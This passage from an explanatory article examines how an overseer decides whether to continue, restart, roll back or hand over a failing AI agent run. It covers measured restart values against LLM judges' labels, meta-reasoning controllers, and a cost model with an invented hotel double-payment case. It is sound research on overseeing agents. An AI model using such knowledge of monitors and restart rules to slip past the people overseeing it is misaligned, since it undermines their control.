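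The judges may still have correctly found what Traverse instructs them to find, which is a decision that was wrong given the evidence. An agent can make such a decision without losing much if it usually recovers. The decisive step is also hard to measure, and in simulated repeats of the procedure, the full schedule of continuations identified it exactly only 28% of the time. This difficulty partly explains the low rate of exact matches. Most of the labelled steps showed no drop at all, which is stronger evidence that judges' labels are a poor guide for restarts.

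### What the measured restarts gained

Shen and colleagues used the curves to estimate what different restart rules would achieve. The measured restart point is the first step at which $R$ exceeds $V$ by at least 0.10:

| When the harness restarts | Success, originally failed runs | Success, all runs of these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 |
| At the measured restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
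| At the decisive step | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| At the point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| At GPT-6 Astra's label | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| At GPT-5.5's label | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| At OpenAI o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Restarting at the measured point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at a judge's label lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

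But the comparison favours the measured points. The researchers had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that a rule based on $V$ would never restart a successful run, while the judges' rules were penalised for false alarms on successful runs. Among failed runs alone, always restarting at step 10 or following GPT-6.1 Sol's labels would have worked better than using the measured point. The measured point's advantage in the last column therefore depends on knowing which runs to leave alone, and the study doesn't show that a live overseer could know this.

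A test with new runs gives firmer evidence that some restarts help. Thirty of the 47 failed runs had a restart point, on average at step 7. For each of these 30, Shen and colleagues started eight new runs with the remaining budget. The new runs succeeded 39% of the time, which is below the forecast of 45% but above the 26% for continuing.

The forecast was too high because the researchers chose restart points after seeing the estimates, picking those where the estimate of $R$ was well above the estimate of $V$. Gaps selected this way are partly luck and tend to shrink when measured again. The effect is easiest to see in the 13 runs with a restart point at step 0. The agent has done nothing by then, so restarting and continuing are the same choice, and any apparent gain is noise. The new runs on those tasks succeeded 26% of the time, almost exactly the estimate for continuing.

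In the other 17 cases, with restarts between steps 2 and 27, the published results imply success rates of 49% for new runs and 25% for continuing. The gap is probably still somewhat too wide, because the researchers also selected for low estimates of $V$. Even so, restarting clearly helped in some of these runs. In one repair of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, none of the continuations from the restart point succeeded, but seven of eight new runs did.

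The estimated gains were smaller with a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 34% of its attempts, compared with 68% for the main agent. Restarting at the measured point raised its expected success by 0.05, while restarting at a judge's label lowered it by 0.03 to 0.13. The weaker agent often needed most of its 100 steps to succeed, so a fresh run with a reduced budget was unlikely to succeed.

An overseer can't measure $V$ this way during a run, because hundreds of continuations would take far more compute than a restart. The restart value is easier to estimate, since the overseer can use a handful of ordinary runs on similar tasks to see how often the agent succeeds and how long it takes. Replay is more useful for training a monitor to estimate $V$ and for checking the monitor's estimates.

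### Controllers that choose among runs

A meta-reasoning controller makes a similar comparison during live work, without measuring either value. In a system from Meta, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, separate the controller from the workers, which are model calls or coding agents that do the task itself. The workers' results stay in a shared memory, and the controller repeats a cycle of four stages:

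- It reviews the new results and rewrites a short account of progress.
- It proposes what to do next, without considering the remaining budget.
- It judges which proposal is worth its cost.
- It assigns the work and chooses which earlier results each worker will see.

A worker may repair an earlier result, check part of it, or start afresh with no earlier results in its context. The controller can also stop and submit any result in memory. A fresh attempt is therefore less risky than an ordinary restart, because the old work is still available if the new attempt is worse. The main drawback is that the new attempt uses some of the budget.

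Dahal and colleagues compared this four-stage controller with one that used the same workers but chose each action in a single model call, with its whole history in the context. At the largest budgets, the four-stage controller scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, it raised GPT-5.5's score from 63.7% to 71.5%.

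The four-stage controller, which deliberates more, outperformed the simpler one only with the larger call budget. On ProgramBench with Claude Opus 4.8, it scored 56.6% against the simpler controller's 62.7% at 400 model calls, and 67.2% against 65.3% at 1,200. The systems also differed in their memory and in how much of the budget they used, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of better restart decisions.

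A controller can also develop lock-in, since a mistaken account of progress may carry over from one cycle to the next. On chess problems, Dahal and colleagues' system did worse than the simpler one, apparently because further checking sometimes led it to abandon correct answers. *MetaCtrl* (2026) works on a smaller scale, deciding whether a single chain of reasoning should continue, simplify, skip redundant steps or conclude. It can shorten unproductive reasoning, but it doesn't decide whether to continue a run or start a new one.

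### Extending the rule to four choices

An overseer can also roll a run back or hand it to a person. The rule below extends Shen and colleagues' comparison to those choices, but their experiments did not test the rule.

Let $V(h_s, b)$ be the chance of success if the agent resumes from step $s$ with $b$ steps left. An overseer at step $t$ then chooses the step $s$ that makes

$$V(h_s, B-t)$$

as large as possible. Continuing means resuming from the current step, restarting means resuming from step 0, and a rollback means resuming from a step in between.

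In the invented task with a budget of 100, suppose every run spends its first 20 steps correctly installing the project and reproducing the bug. The current run has reached step 55, so 45 steps remain. A restart has to repeat the first 20 steps and succeeds with probability 0.125. A rollback to step 20 keeps that work. Of the eight earlier runs, the five that succeeded needed 20, 30, 35, 40 and 70 more steps from that point, so four would have finished within 45. Rolling back therefore succeeds with probability 0.50, twice the probability for continuing.

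There is a general reason why a good earlier state can beat a fresh start. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, point out that the chance of success from the start is the average of the chances from all the prefixes the model might produce:

$$p_0 = \mathbb{E}[q(h)]$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance of success from the start and $q(h)$ is the chance from prefix $h$. Unless all prefixes are equally good, some must be better than starting over. But a particular failed run may not contain a better one, and if it does, the overseer still has to find it. Hu and colleagues tested 600 prefixes from hard maths problems. Of the measures they tried, the model's average uncertainty while writing a prefix was the best predictor of success, but the correlation was only −0.23, which is too weak to choose a restore point with any confidence.

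In one of Shen and colleagues' Django runs, the work up to step 70 was worth keeping. All eight continuations from that step succeeded, compared with half of the fresh runs, but the original run still failed. Returning to step 70 would probably have been much better than restarting, as long as enough steps remained.

Each kind of reset needs its own estimate of value. When an agent gave three invalid responses in a row, Jain and Vedam cleared its conversation but kept its files. None of the 20 runs with this reset succeeded, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 57%. Fresh-run results would not have predicted this, because a fresh run also starts with clean files.

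Chances of success are not enough when the choices differ in cost or could do lasting harm. For each choice $a$, an overseer can estimate

$$U_a = P_a S - C_a - Q_a H$$

$P_a$ is the chance of success, and $S$ is the value of success. $C_a$ is the remaining cost, including model use, delay and people's time. $Q_a$ is the chance of irreversible harm, and $H$ is the size of that harm.

Suppose an agent is booking a hotel room and has lost track of whether it has already paid. A correct booking is worth $100 to the user, and a second, non-refundable payment would cost $200. The other numbers are also invented:

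| Choice | Chance of success | Cost | Chance of paying twice | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.25 | $2 | 0.02 | $19 |
| Roll back | 0.55 | $3 | 0.10 | $32 |
| Restart | 0.60 | $4 | 0.20 | $16 |
| Hand over | 0.95 | $40 | 0.01 | $53 |

Restarting gives the agent its best chance of finishing without a person, but it has the lowest net value because the new run has no record of the earlier payment and could pay again. Handing over to a person is the best choice despite the cost of their time. If a second payment were impossible, restarting would be worth $56 and handing over $55, so the overseer could reasonably restart.

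As with any rollback, checking with the hotel first would reduce the risk. Pausing the run during that check usually keeps all four choices open, unless a deadline is close or a process the agent started is still running.
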